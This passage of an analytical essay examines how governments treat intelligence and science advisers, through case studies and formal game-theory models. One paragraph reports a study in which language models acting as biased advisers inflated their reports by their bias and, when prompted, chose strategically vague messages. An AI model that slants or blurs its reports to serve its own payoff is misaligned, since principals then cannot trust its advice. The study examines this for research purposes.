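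Advisers may have to compete with raw reports as well as with other experts. In July 2026 a White House task force released raw intelligence about the 2020 election, and Trump used it to argue that China had interfered. The agencies had weighed the evidence together and concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". Raw reports contain claims that no one has yet checked against other sources, so a principal who picks from them can find support for almost anything. Curlee points to one released CIA note that had no date and didn't identify the office that wrote it. Principals can also pick the intelligence they prefer more easily when agencies stop working together. Morgan Muir, a former senior intelligence official who briefed President George W. Bush, told Reuters that the agencies then become "little lily pads" and everybody can pick their own to listen to.

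Rival advisers can be useful, and one might have caught the CIA's mistake over Sihanoukville sooner, although other agencies argued with the economists for five years without persuading them. The danger lies more in who chooses the rival and when. A principal who asks for a second opinion before seeing the first is probably looking for errors, but one who asks only after bad news may just want a more welcome answer.

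A principal can also disown past findings or stop sending new ones to outside readers. When the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports in February 2026, Senator Tom Cotton said that he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence", according to CNN (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's leading Democrat accused the administration of undermining inconvenient assessments. Gabbard's office had briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers after the attack on Iran in June 2025, and did so again after Maduro's capture, accusing lawmakers of leaks. Both times, Congress, the outside audience that American analysts rely on most, lost their reports just after the president had used force.

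## Science advice: comparing advisers inside and outside government

Scientists who advise governments usually have an outside audience, which most intelligence analysts lack. Many keep a university post while they advise, and other scientists can check much of their evidence. Yet they describe the same dilemma as the intelligence officers. Knowledge4Policy's *Can science advice mechanisms be both independent and policy relevant?* (2025), a blog post on a European Commission website, describes the benefits of both independence and closeness. Independence stops politicians and officials from biasing the advice, which makes it more credible to the public. Closeness helps advisers understand the practical side of policymaking, and officials who feel that the advice is partly their own are more likely to use it. The post's author thinks advisers can balance the two but will never eliminate the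 tension.

The European Commission's solution is to divide the work. Its chief scientific advisers and SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, review the evidence and write recommendations independently, while a secretariat inside the Commission keeps the advice relevant to its policy agenda. This seems to protect the scientists' conclusions better than their choice of questions, since keeping the advice relevant presumably lets the secretariat influence what they study.

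Other bodies involve officials from the first draft of the question to the final advice. One adviser said their organisation had slowly adopted this approach after years of keeping policymakers at a safe distance. Another had trouble persuading researchers to try it, who feared that officials would micromanage them. Some of these researchers had felt trapped when others misused their advice.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

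The best-known research on the subject adds a third side to the Commission's dilemma. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash and colleagues (2003) concluded that effective efforts to apply science to environmental and development problems make knowledge credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings.

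Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, define the three terms in their title. Knowledge is credible if people think it is scientifically sound, and relevant if it responds to what policymakers and society need. It is legitimate if people think its producers were open about their methods and fair to everyone with a stake.

Two of these requirements, relevance and credibility, resemble the stages of a successful warning in Sherman Kent's account, because officials are more likely to read relevant advice and to believe credible advice. Legitimacy has no counterpart there, probably because Kent was writing about advice that only officials would see. A president who reads a secret estimate doesn't need to know whether fishermen or drug companies had a fair chance to comment on it.

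Efforts to meet one requirement can make another harder to meet. Sarkki and colleagues describe four common conflicts:

- Advisers who answer quickly are more relevant, but they have less time to check their work or consult everyone affected.
- A simple message is easier to use, but it leaves out uncertainties, and critics can attack it for that.
- Scientists who study only what policymakers ask for may miss new problems, while those who follow their own interests may never answer a question anyone in government has.
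- Time that researchers spend with officials is time away from the research that makes them worth consulting.

The paper also cites two earlier studies that show the conflict clearly. In the first, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to be fair to many conflicting views when it wrote its scenarios of the future, and produced many complicated ones. Fewer and simpler scenarios would have been more useful, but would have excluded unusual views. In the second, scientists worked closely with policymakers on a tool for managing water. The tool was highly relevant, but some of the other people it affected doubted that it was credible or fair.

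The water study bears most directly on the trade-off between closeness and independence. Scientists who worked closely with policymakers lost credibility with outsiders but, unexpectedly, there is no sign that those policymakers trusted them less. An adviser whose only reader is the principal might therefore lose no credibility by working closely. Credibility in this research also means how sound the advice looks. Whether advisers look independent or compromised does not determine whether they are right, so these studies provide little evidence about whether distance makes advisers more honest.

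The evidence for the four conflicts is fairly thin. Sarkki and colleagues held two workshops of 11 people each and interviewed eight more, nearly all of them about biodiversity, then searched the material for statements about tensions. This is a good way to find out what kinds of conflict occur, but it can't show how often they occur or how much relevance is lost for a given gain in credibility.

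### Widening the options or arguing for one

Roger Pielke, an American researcher on science policy, thinks the role an adviser takes matters more than the adviser's independence. He distinguishes an issue advocate, who argues for a particular course of action, from an honest broker, who sets out the available courses and what the evidence suggests about each, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. If a town asked for advice on floods, an advocate might tell the council to build a wall. A broker would compare the wall with raising the houses, buying out the owners or accepting a flood every 20 years, and might add an option the council had not considered.

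Pielke told Cartlidge (2014), in *The power and pitfalls of science advice*, that advocates are central to a healthy democracy but that brokers are in short supply. In an article for Research Professional News, he distinguishes brokering from the more common job of summarising what scientists know about a factual question. He prefers committees to a single eminent adviser because brokering usually requires economists and social scientists as well.

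Many advisers accept the broker's role, at least in principle. Peter Gluckman, then New Zealand's chief science adviser, told Cartlidge that his job meant "leaving the values stuff to the politician". Anne Glover, who advised the Commission, believed all the evidence showed that genetically modified crops were safe, but accepted that politicians might have ethical or economic reasons to oppose growing them. She only wanted them to know the evidence and be open about why they were rejecting it.

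Advisers who want a hearing have a practical reason not to take sides. Lippmann thought that experts who do so lose their authority, and Penny Sackett's career may be an example. As Australia's chief scientist, she said publicly in 2010 that the country was "not acting with sufficient speed" on climate change, after the government had put its emissions trading scheme on hold. She resigned within nine months, halfway through a five-year term, citing personal and professional reasons. James Wilsdon, who studies science advice, told Cartlidge that he did not know how far the remark had contributed to her resignation.

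Sarkki and colleagues are less sure that brokers always get more of a hearing. They suggest that brokering probably makes advisers more credible, but clear lobbying may sometimes work better. A broker also chooses which options to list, and can steer the principal by leaving one out. Kendall's contingent predictions had the same weakness, since an analyst could choose which conditions to mention.

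Pielke used the distinction to attack a proposal for protecting advisers. In 2012 a House of Lords committee recommended that chief scientific advisers in British government departments should come from outside the civil service and have a protected budget, a seat on the departmental board and direct access to ministers. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, found the suggestion that officials couldn't give independent advice "very insulting". Pielke thought the plan would encourage advisers to challenge ministers' decisions and turn them into unelected decision-makers.

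Pielke's objection is a good argument against giving advisers a say in the decision. It is weaker against the protected budget or outside recruitment, because an adviser with those protections can report an unwelcome finding and then accept whatever the minister decides. The Lords were in effect proposing an adviser who is both close and protected, the arrangement that did best in the invented example at the start. Pielke doesn't explain why such an adviser could not also be an honest broker.

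### Chief scientists inside British departments

In British government departments, advisers with the same title can differ widely in influence. In 2011 the Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, scored 15 departments on how they treated their chief scientific advisers, using criteria such as academic experience, meetings with ministers and control over budgets. Jump (2011), in *Influence wielded by chief scientific advisers ‘varies hugely’*, reports that only six departments did well on at least half of the criteria and that four had no chief scientific adviser at the time.

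The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found much the same in 2018. Sasse, in *Can the Government's new chief scientist transform the role of expert advice*, writes that the adviser at the environment department belonged to the senior executive team, chaired important committees and had a staff of 30. Advisers elsewhere worked two days a week with one assistant, and some were "marginal" figures whom officials left out of important decisions and rarely saw. Departments were free to define the role, and some had defined it in ways that avoided strong independent challenge.

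The government's chief scientific adviser advises the prime minister and leads the network of departmental advisers. Soon after taking the job, Patrick Vallance told a Lords committee that there was no point in an adviser who sits to one side and thinks thoughts when "nobody can hear them or wants to listen to them". A department can make sure its adviser is heard by providing staff, hours and a seat at meetings, but none of these will make a minister want the advice.

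All these advisers work inside departments, so their place in the organisation cannot explain the differences between them. Staff and time may explain some of the differences. But a department that already values science will both listen to its adviser and provide 30 staff, so a large staff may be partly a sign of influence rather than its cause. The environment department was among the best performers in 2011 and still stood out in 2018, which is consistent with either explanation.

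Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist who advised the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic, had a different complaint. She told Nature (2024) that her group could only answer the questions policymakers sent it, and that nobody told the group whether its answers had been useful. She accepted that policymakers decide, but thought advisers work better in a continuing relationship in which they can ask questions too. Although her group had a formal place in the system, it knew little about what policymakers needed.

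Outside bodies can lose influence by being slow. The research arm of the American National Academies, which are independent of the government, typically took 18 months to produce a major report, and requests gradually fell because policymakers could not wait that long. During the pandemic it finished some reports in a few weeks. The Academies plan to remain able to work that quickly, which should help them get a hearing without moving closer to government.

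### What specialists think of their own influence

In 2024 the journal Nature surveyed specialists in science advice around the world, and 78% agreed that science advisers lack influence in government. Nature sent the survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for science advice. Of these, 393 (between 6% and 7%) answered at least part of it, and no more than 331 answered the question on influence. About half worked in research, and about half in government or an advisory group.

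People who feel ignored may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents also had a stake in the answer, because advisers and researchers would gain if governments listened to them more. More than 60% agreed with each of the eight obstacles to good advice for which Nature printed results, from misinformation to a lack of relevant research, so some respondents may have been ready to agree with any complaint.

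Even a perfect sample of specialists would provide only opinions. Knowing whether advice changed a decision requires knowing what the person being advised would have done without it, and advisers are often poorly placed to judge that. Solly Zuckerman, Britain's first government chief scientific adviser, is said to have arrived in a crisis, spoken and left no sign that he had been involved. A survey of outsiders would have counted him as having no influence. It is just as easy to overstate influence, since an adviser may take credit for a course the minister had already chosen.

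The respondents' answers are not entirely consistent either. Nearly 60% said that science had successfully informed pandemic policy in their country. They may have meant that governments listen in emergencies and forget afterwards, which is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. The survey also did not compare advisers inside government with those outside, so it provides no evidence on whether distance from government reduces influence.

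Open conflicts between advisers and governments are more informative, because they show what a principal does when advice becomes a nuisance.

### Nixon abolishes his science committee, 1973

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were mostly university scientists who served part-time. They had no secure place on the committee, but they could risk displeasing the president because they did not depend on him for a living. Their advice to him was largely confidential.

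Under Nixon, some of these scientists opposed his policies in public. Several former presidential science advisers testified against Safeguard, the missile defence system for which Laird had wanted an intelligence estimate changed. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, had led a review that advised the White House against building a supersonic airliner. The administration kept the review secret and went on supporting the aircraft. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the project, and Congress cut off its funding the following year. The government released his review only after a lawsuit.

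Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office in 1973, and made the head of the National Science Foundation his science adviser as an extra duty. The official reason was to shrink the president's staff. Many scientists believed he was punishing them for Safeguard and the airliner. They may well have been right, but Nixon was reorganising much of the White House at the time, and the committee's influence had been declining for years.

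The members' outside careers protected them but not the committee. Garwin remained a prominent scientist, while the president lost experts who could tell him privately that a project was a bad idea. Nixon had some reason to feel wronged. A leader who expects his confidential advisers to testify against him will be careful what he shows them, even if, like Garwin, they reveal no secrets. But Nixon had already rejected the advice on the airliner, so Garwin's silence would have preserved the relationship without giving the finding any influence. His testimony brought it to Congress, which could act on it. In 1976 Congress established a new White House science office by law, so that a president could no longer abolish it by himself.

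### The dismissal of David Nutt, 2009

David Nutt chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which had stronger legal protection than Nixon's committee. A 1971 act established the council and required ministers to consult it before changing a drug's legal class, though they did not have to follow its advice. The home secretary could dismiss the council's chair. Nutt was a university professor, so he did not depend on the post for his living.

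In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest of the three classes. The government moved it up to class B anyway. In October 2009 Nutt criticised the decision in a published lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him. In remarks Pielke quotes, Johnson said that the government's messages on drugs had to be clear and that "as an adviser you do nothing to undermine public understanding of them".

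Pielke thinks the case shows what happens when people expect advisers to challenge ministers on policy. He argues that drugs policy involves science but that science does not determine it. That is true, and Nutt did go beyond reporting evidence when he criticised a decision the minister had already taken. But a ranking of drugs by harm is a scientific finding, and the legal classes are supposed to reflect harm, so Nutt could hardly have published the ranking without implying that the classes were wrong. Johnson's rule would have required him to keep quiet about a finding because it made the policy look bad.

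The dismissal almost certainly brought the lecture more readers. Several members of the council resigned in protest, and Nutt and other scientists set up an independent committee on drugs. In 2010 the government published principles that recognised its advisers' academic freedom. Cannabis nevertheless stayed in class B. Nutt had a large outside audience, but the public was divided on drugs and no one outside the government could overrule the minister. Garwin's audience, by contrast, had controlled the money for the airliner.

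### The official SAGE and its rival, 2020

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together government and university scientists in a crisis. Vallance led it during the Covid-19 pandemic with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. Whitty's post is statutory, but no law defines Vallance's, as the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* explains. Walker, a former council member of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, thought their rank made them too loyal. Both were permanent secretaries, the highest grade in the civil service, and he argued that they told ministers the truth in private but would not complain in public when ministers ignored them or distorted their figures. The university scientists on SAGE had more freedom to speak because they had jobs to return to.

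At first the government did not publish SAGE's membership or details of its meetings. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, and other scientists responded by founding Independent SAGE, which broadcast public briefings for more than three years. The group had no official access to ministers. It also needed no protection from them, although Walker writes that Conservative newspapers attacked its members' reputations.

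Deenan Pillay, who chaired Independent SAGE for two years, told Nature that the group complemented SAGE by talking to the public, and that its recommendations broadly agreed with what SAGE published. Pielke thinks it often undermined SAGE's standing by challenging official advice, and says even members of Parliament confused the two groups. Both could be right, since a group can agree with SAGE's science and still lead people to wonder why the government needed a second opinion. It would be very difficult to show that Independent SAGE changed a particular decision, because the two groups often made similar recommendations at the same time.

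The official group gained an outside audience when the government began publishing its papers in May 2020. On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short lockdown, which it called a circuit breaker, to bring infections down. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chose milder measures. The minutes came out three weeks later, and the next day the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker. Johnson announced a national lockdown on 31 October. Hospitals were filling up by then, so he might have done so even if the minutes had not been published. But Parliament learned from them what he had rejected, without any adviser having to resign or give a lecture. Because publication was routine, SAGE's members did not have to make their advice public themselves, as Garwin and Nutt had, and they avoided the charge of disloyalty.

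OCTA Research, an unofficial group in the Philippines, became a leading source of advice during the pandemic, which suggests that such groups can also win over politicians directly. One of its members, Benjamin Vallejo, told Nature that it had communicated with politicians in a way that "wouldn't threaten their public credibility". His explanation fits Rovner's argument that leaders put pressure on advisers who embarrass them in public, but it doesn't show whether the group ever toned down a finding.

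### The American vaccine committee since 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the American government on vaccines since 1964. Its outside experts review the evidence in public, vote, and send recommendations to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine without charge. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme provides free to poor children.

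A 1972 law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership, and the vaccine committee's members must declare their ties to industry, but they have no secure tenure. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Tirrell and Christensen, 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week*). During his confirmation he had promised senators that he would not alter it, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

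Many of the new members shared Kennedy's views. They voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns and to weaken the recommendation on Covid-19 vaccines. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that they had focused on a single hepatitis B study and passed over dozens of others. Robert Malone, a new member, had hinted on a podcast that the committee might act against Covid-19 vaccines where the drug regulator would not. In January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for children from 17 to 11.

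Kennedy could have kept the old committee and ignored it, as presidents usually do with unwelcome intelligence. The CDC director is free to reject the committee's recommendations. But each rejection would have been public, and a secretary who wants changes to the vaccine schedule gains more from a committee that votes for them. The committee's legal influence probably gave Kennedy more reason to replace it. If so, giving advice automatic effects makes it harder to ignore but gives the official who receives it a stronger reason to choose the advisers.

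Malone and his wife, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, defend the replacement by pointing out that earlier administrations had done the same.

In 2021 the Biden administration removed the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, and a court rejected the advisers' challenge. Robert Malone is hardly a neutral source, but the precedent shows that such advisers have little security under either party. It does not show whether Kennedy's choices were balanced or qualified.

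On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled for the medical societies that had sued. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that he blocked 13 of the new members, suspended the committee's votes under Kennedy and stopped the January cuts. The government appealed only the part of the order on the members. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeal judge said it was hard to know what harm that part was meant to address.

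Kennedy kept trying to change the system by other means. In June he issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. His department said the charter would improve transparency and preserve the committee's mission, but a lawyer for the societies told CIDRAP that it only made things look better on paper. In August the department asked for public comments on whether to change the categories of vaccine recommendation, to support a separate task force and a new presidential order (HHS, *Request for Information*, 2026).

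The committee stopped meeting after the March ruling. In late 2026 Kennedy had still not seated replacements, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, and his department was taking nominations until the end of December. The court had stopped Kennedy from using the advisers he chose, but it could not give him others or make him listen to them.

The earlier committee's members are gone, but its older recommendations still stand, and the insurers' trade association has promised that its members will keep covering recommended vaccines until the end of 2027. Professional societies have published their own guidance, but they can't replace the committee's legal role. Regulators approved a new flu vaccine in August 2026, but private insurers do not have to pay for it because it has no recommendation. Jason Goldman, a former president of one of the societies, called their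 guidance a "Band-Aid" in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The article's publisher was among those who sued.

### What carries over to intelligence

A scientist dismissed as a government adviser can work elsewhere and still has access to the evidence. Nutt could go on publishing about drugs, and the medical societies could review the same vaccine trials as the committee. An intelligence officer who loses a security clearance also loses access to the files, and nobody outside government can redo the estimate. Secure tenure therefore matters more for intelligence analysts than for scientists.

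The effect of an outside audience depends on what it can do. Congress could stop the airliner, for example, but Nutt's readers had no power to reclassify cannabis. Such an audience is harder to arrange for secret advice, although intelligence has occasionally had a similar effect when governments released it, as with the 2007 estimate on Iran. Intelligence agencies would find it difficult to publish minutes routinely, as SAGE does, because minutes that identify a source may get someone killed. Regular reports to a legislature's intelligence committee are a closer equivalent, but the executive can withhold them, as Gabbard's office did.

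Secrecy may also spare analysts some of the trouble that Garwin and Nutt faced for speaking in public, as Helms's private memorandum to Johnson suggests. However, quarrels over secret advice are much less likely to become known.

The experience of Britain's departmental advisers applies more easily to intelligence analysts, because it doesn't depend on publicity. An analyst who worked two days a week with one assistant would struggle in any ministry, and a late estimate is as useless as a late scientific report. Analysts would also recognize the role of Pielke's honest broker, since they are supposed to avoid recommending policies. To fill that role, though, Kent's analysts would have had to consider American options more freely than they did.

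The rule that Murphy enforced has no real counterpart in intelligence. The 1972 law requires advisory committees to be balanced, but it exempts those that advise the CIA. Team B, the panel of hardliners that reviewed the estimates of Soviet forces in 1976, therefore did not have to include anyone who disagreed. A legislature could extend the requirement to such panels without revealing secrets. Enforcing it would be harder, because the medical societies could sue only after they learned who was on the committee and how its members voted.

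## Formal models: when a rational principal listens

Presidents push away advisers they distrust, so the historical cases cannot show whether presidents stopped listening because of the distance or the distrust. Economists and political scientists have studied the question with small mathematical models of one adviser and one principal, in which they can change what the adviser wants or how he earns his pay and hold everything else fixed. Most of these models assume a very rational principal who knows what the adviser might gain from each report, discounts the report accordingly, and wants only to make the right decision. Real principals may be nothing like this, so the models are better evidence of when it is reasonable to ignore an adviser than of what presidents do.

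### An adviser who always wants a little more

In the best-known model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser knows a fact that the principal needs. He can send her a message without penalty, and she cannot check it before she decides. They want nearly the same thing, but both know that he always prefers a somewhat larger response than she does. For example, he might be a general who knows how serious a threat is and always wants a few more troops than the president would send if she knew it too.

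If the president believed exact figures, the general would inflate them, so she cannot take them at face value. But she can believe a rough message such as "low", "medium" or "high", because the general wants only a few more troops, and calling a medium threat high would get him too many. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this coarse form in every equilibrium, meaning any situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

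The standard version represents the fact as a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants her decision to match the number, and the adviser wants it to be higher by b. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the decision made and the one that person wanted. The adviser can send N distinct messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Each message covers a range of values, and the lowest range has a width of [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] ÷ N. Each range is 4b wider than the one below it, so messages about the highest values are the least precise.

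Suppose that b is 0.05. Three messages are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The messages cover ranges about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, with breaks near 0.13 and 0.47. The principal chooses the middle of the range she is told, about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the truth lies exactly at the upper break, the adviser would like a decision of about 0.52, halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so he is indifferent between the two messages. The principal's typical error (the square root of her average loss) falls from 0.29 without advice to 0.13 with it.

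If b is 0.25, even two messages are impossible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 would have to be below 1 and it equals 1. The adviser therefore conveys no information, and the principal does best to ignore him and choose 0.5 every time, even though the adviser knows the truth and both agree that a larger threat calls for a larger response.

The adviser loses from this as well. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that both sides in this version prefer more informative communication. When b is 0.05, the adviser's average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the principal could always learn the exact truth from him. He would therefore welcome a rule that prevented him from lying.

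In the model, where the adviser works and how often he meets the principal matter only if they change his goals or what she believes about them. If he shares her goals, she can believe everything he says, however far away he works. Differing goals destroy communication, and at a b of 0.25 even an adviser across the corridor is useless to her. Nixon's treatment of the CIA fits this fairly well, since he thought its analysts had political aims of their own. The model doesn't settle whether protecting an adviser helps. Protection brings his goals closer to the principal's real interests if he was slanting reports out of fear, but it may free him to pursue a cause, as some of the CIA's economists apparently did over Sihanoukville.

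Shared goals do not guarantee a hearing. Any model of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the principal ignores every message and the adviser, knowing this, puts nothing useful into them. Neither has a reason to change first, because the principal gains nothing by reading empty reports and the adviser gains nothing by improving reports that she doesn't read. An agency could fall into this state after a few bad years and stay there even under a new president who wanted good analysis.

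The harm done by a difference in goals also depends on the question. Wolitzky shows that a slightly biased adviser can be completely honest when only a few answers are possible. If the truth must be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, an adviser with a b of 0.05 who overstates it by one step moves the decision by 0.25, far more than he wants. An analyst might therefore be truthful about whether a country has a missile programme but not about how many missiles it has. A biased adviser may also be believable when he compares options. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who cares only about making a sale can truthfully tell a customer which of two goods is better.

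In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's position and told each one the true number, its bias and the payoffs. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a range as the theory predicts. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A principal who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number, so the messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, which suggests that they can be strategically vague when prompted. The exaggeration was harmless only because the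 bias was known, and a real principal who did not know the bias could not correct for it.

### Why a friend's objection counts for more

Calvert (1985), in the *Journal of Politics*, studied a principal who already leans towards one option and receives imperfect advice. He showed that a purely rational principal may do best to consult an adviser who leans the same way, even if that advice is no easier to get and she gets no pleasure from agreement. Such an adviser approves most plans, so the principal learns little from his approval, but he objects only when the evidence is very bad. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser cannot give.

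In an invented example, a principal thinks that 70% of the plans she favours are good. A friendly adviser approves 99% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. A neutral adviser approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The table shows what each adviser would say about 100 such plans.

| | Friendly adviser | Neutral adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans he approves | 69.3 | 56 |
| Good plans he opposes | 0.7 | 14 |
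| Bad plans he approves | 18 | 6 |
| Bad plans he opposes | 12 | 24 |
| Chance that a plan he opposes is good | 5.5% | 37% |

The friend opposes 12.7 plans, of which 0.7 are good, so his objection lowers the chance that a plan is good from 70% to about 5.5%. The neutral adviser opposes 38 plans, of which 14 are good, so his objection lowers it only to about 37%. If the principal drops a plan only when that chance is below 30%, she listens to the friend and ignores the neutral adviser. But the friend objects to only 40% of the 30 bad plans, so she goes ahead with the other 18.

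Her 30% rule makes sense if a good plan gains her 7 points and a bad one loses her 3. With no advice, she would carry out all 100 plans and gain 400 points. Following the friend would give her about 431. Obeying the neutral adviser would give her 374, less than she would get with no advice, because he would talk her out of 14 good plans. An outsider could mistake her choice to listen to friends and ignore a neutral expert for a wish to be flattered.

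The result depends heavily on the stakes. The neutral adviser is the better choice when a bad plan loses more than about 1.1 times what a good one gains. If the loss is three times the gain, following him gains 38 points for every 15 gained by following the friend. Decisions to go to war probably belong in this category, so Calvert's argument is a weaker defence of a president consulting only supporters about an invasion than about a tax credit.

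The result also depends on the advisers saying only yes or no. Suppose the neutral adviser also said how strongly he objected, and his strongest objections covered 40% of bad plans and 1% of good ones. The principal could heed only those objections and do as well as she would with the friend. A neutral adviser can therefore overcome some of his disadvantage by giving probabilities and reasons, which let the principal apply her own standard of caution rather than his.

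An adviser whose objections are convincing may still be of little use. An adviser who opposed only 4% of bad plans and 0.1% of good ones would be exactly as convincing as the friend when he objected, but he would stop only about one bad plan in 25. A frightened adviser could easily behave this way.

Calvert's reasoning implies that Trump should have taken Gabbard's unwelcome analysis of Iran seriously, because she was an ally. He may have dismissed it because he thought she was only passing on the agencies' opinion rather than giving an ally's own judgment. He may also have been more certain, or less interested in the truth, than the principal in Calvert's model.

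Calvert's argument concerns an adviser's leanings, but principals often have to choose between a loyal adviser and one who knows more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who has some imprecise information of her own and can consult either adviser or both. If the expert's aims are close enough to hers, she consults both. If they differ somewhat more, she drops the loyal adviser, for reasons that have to do with the expert's incentives to tell the truth. If they differ a great deal, she drops the expert and keeps the loyal adviser.

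The expert tells the truth as long as a lie would move the leader's decision too far past the outcome he prefers, and every extra source of information reduces the effect of his report. In this set-up, when the leader consults only the expert, a false report moves her decision by 0.25, so he is honest if his bias is at most half of that, or 0.125. If she also consulted another adviser who knew as much, a false report would move it by only 0.20, and the limit would fall to 0.10. An expert with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be truthful if she consulted him alone, but would not be truthful if she consulted both. The loyal adviser knows less than the expert, so consulting him lowers the limit by less.

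Consulting a rival therefore has a drawback, though it looked like one of the easier ways for a president to deal with an unwelcome adviser. It helps more when each adviser knows the whole truth, because any disagreement then proves that someone is lying. Intelligence analysts seldom know that much, and they often disagree honestly.

Migrow and colleagues also use their model to explain why new leaders replace career advisers. A leader whose views are far from her predecessors' should sometimes dismiss even very competent advisers, because she can't trust what they tell her. This reasoning could justify some of the recent dismissals in Washington, but only if the analysts' aims differed from the president's in a way that affected their reports.

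### How pay produces yes-men

None of these advisers has to be paid to work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, models an employee who does. The manager wants him to find something out, but she can't observe his effort or check his answer directly. She can only compare his answer with her own rough impression of the truth. If both have studied the same question, their answers should be similar, so she pays him more when his answer is close to hers. This gives him a reason to work, but also a reason to guess what she thinks and move his report towards it.

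An analyst might have evidence that points to 100 enemy tanks and hear that his commander expects 60. If her opinion is worth a little as evidence, his most accurate estimate might be 95. But he is paid the most for reporting his guess at the number she will have in mind when she judges his work, which might be 75. The commander is not vain and wants the true figure, but she has made him a yes-man by judging his work against her own view to make sure he does his job.

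Stronger incentives make a subordinate work harder but also conform more to his manager's opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do best to abandon incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty. He also expects firms with this problem to centralise decisions, presumably because a manager gains little from consulting people who repeat her opinion.

Like Prendergast's flat pay, secure tenure removes an adviser's reward for agreeing with the principal, but it also removes a reason to work hard. If tenure makes his reports more honest without making them much less informed, a rational principal should listen to him more, because his agreement is now informative. Prendergast's principal never gave attention as a reward for leaving out bad news, so a protected adviser would not lose her attention by reporting it.

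An employer may not have to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a better-designed contract can secure both in Prendergast's setting. But such a contract has to be precise, and the employer has to stick to it. An analyst's reward is more often a promotion or a senior official's compliment, and compliments aren't set by contract. Prendergast's problem is therefore likely to persist in government, even if it can be solved in theory.

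### How a good reputation can silence an honest adviser

Tenure does not help with the problem that Morris identified in *Political Correctness* (2001). The adviser in his model may want exactly what the principal wants and have no job or pay at stake, but the principal suspects that he may be someone who would recommend the same thing whatever the evidence. After each decision, she learns whether his advice was right, updates her opinion of him, and then needs his advice on something else.

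One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance that the analyst is honest, with evidence that is right 75% of the time, and a 50% chance that he is a communist sympathiser, who would always recommend better relations. If the analyst recommends better relations and turns out to be right, the principal's belief in his honesty still falls to 43%, because a sympathiser would have said the same. If he turns out to be wrong, it falls to 20%. If he recommends against better relations, it rises to 100%, even if he is wrong, because no sympathiser would have said that.

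These changes affect his future influence. Suppose she again starts at 50% on the next question. A recommendation of the suspect kind would move her to 75% if she trusted him completely, to 58% if she were half sure of him, and only to 53% if her trust had fallen to 20%. An honest analyst who cares about the next question therefore has a reason to lie about this one, even though his only aim is to be heard when he is right.

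Once the principal realises that even honest analysts avoid recommending better relations, she learns nothing from a recommendation against better relations. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the analyst's advice conveys no information at all. Lying also fails to protect the analyst's reputation, because the principal can no longer tell honest analysts from sympathisers.

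Morris's argument is a strong objection to saving up goodwill. Betts thought an intelligence chief might reasonably stay quiet on a minor issue to be heard on a major one, but Morris predicts that advice on minor issues becomes worthless. Morris's argument also supports Sherman Kent's warning that analysts who put influence first end up losing it. However, it assumes that the principal sees through the tactic, and a president who dealt with an adviser on dozens of subjects might never notice what the adviser had left out.

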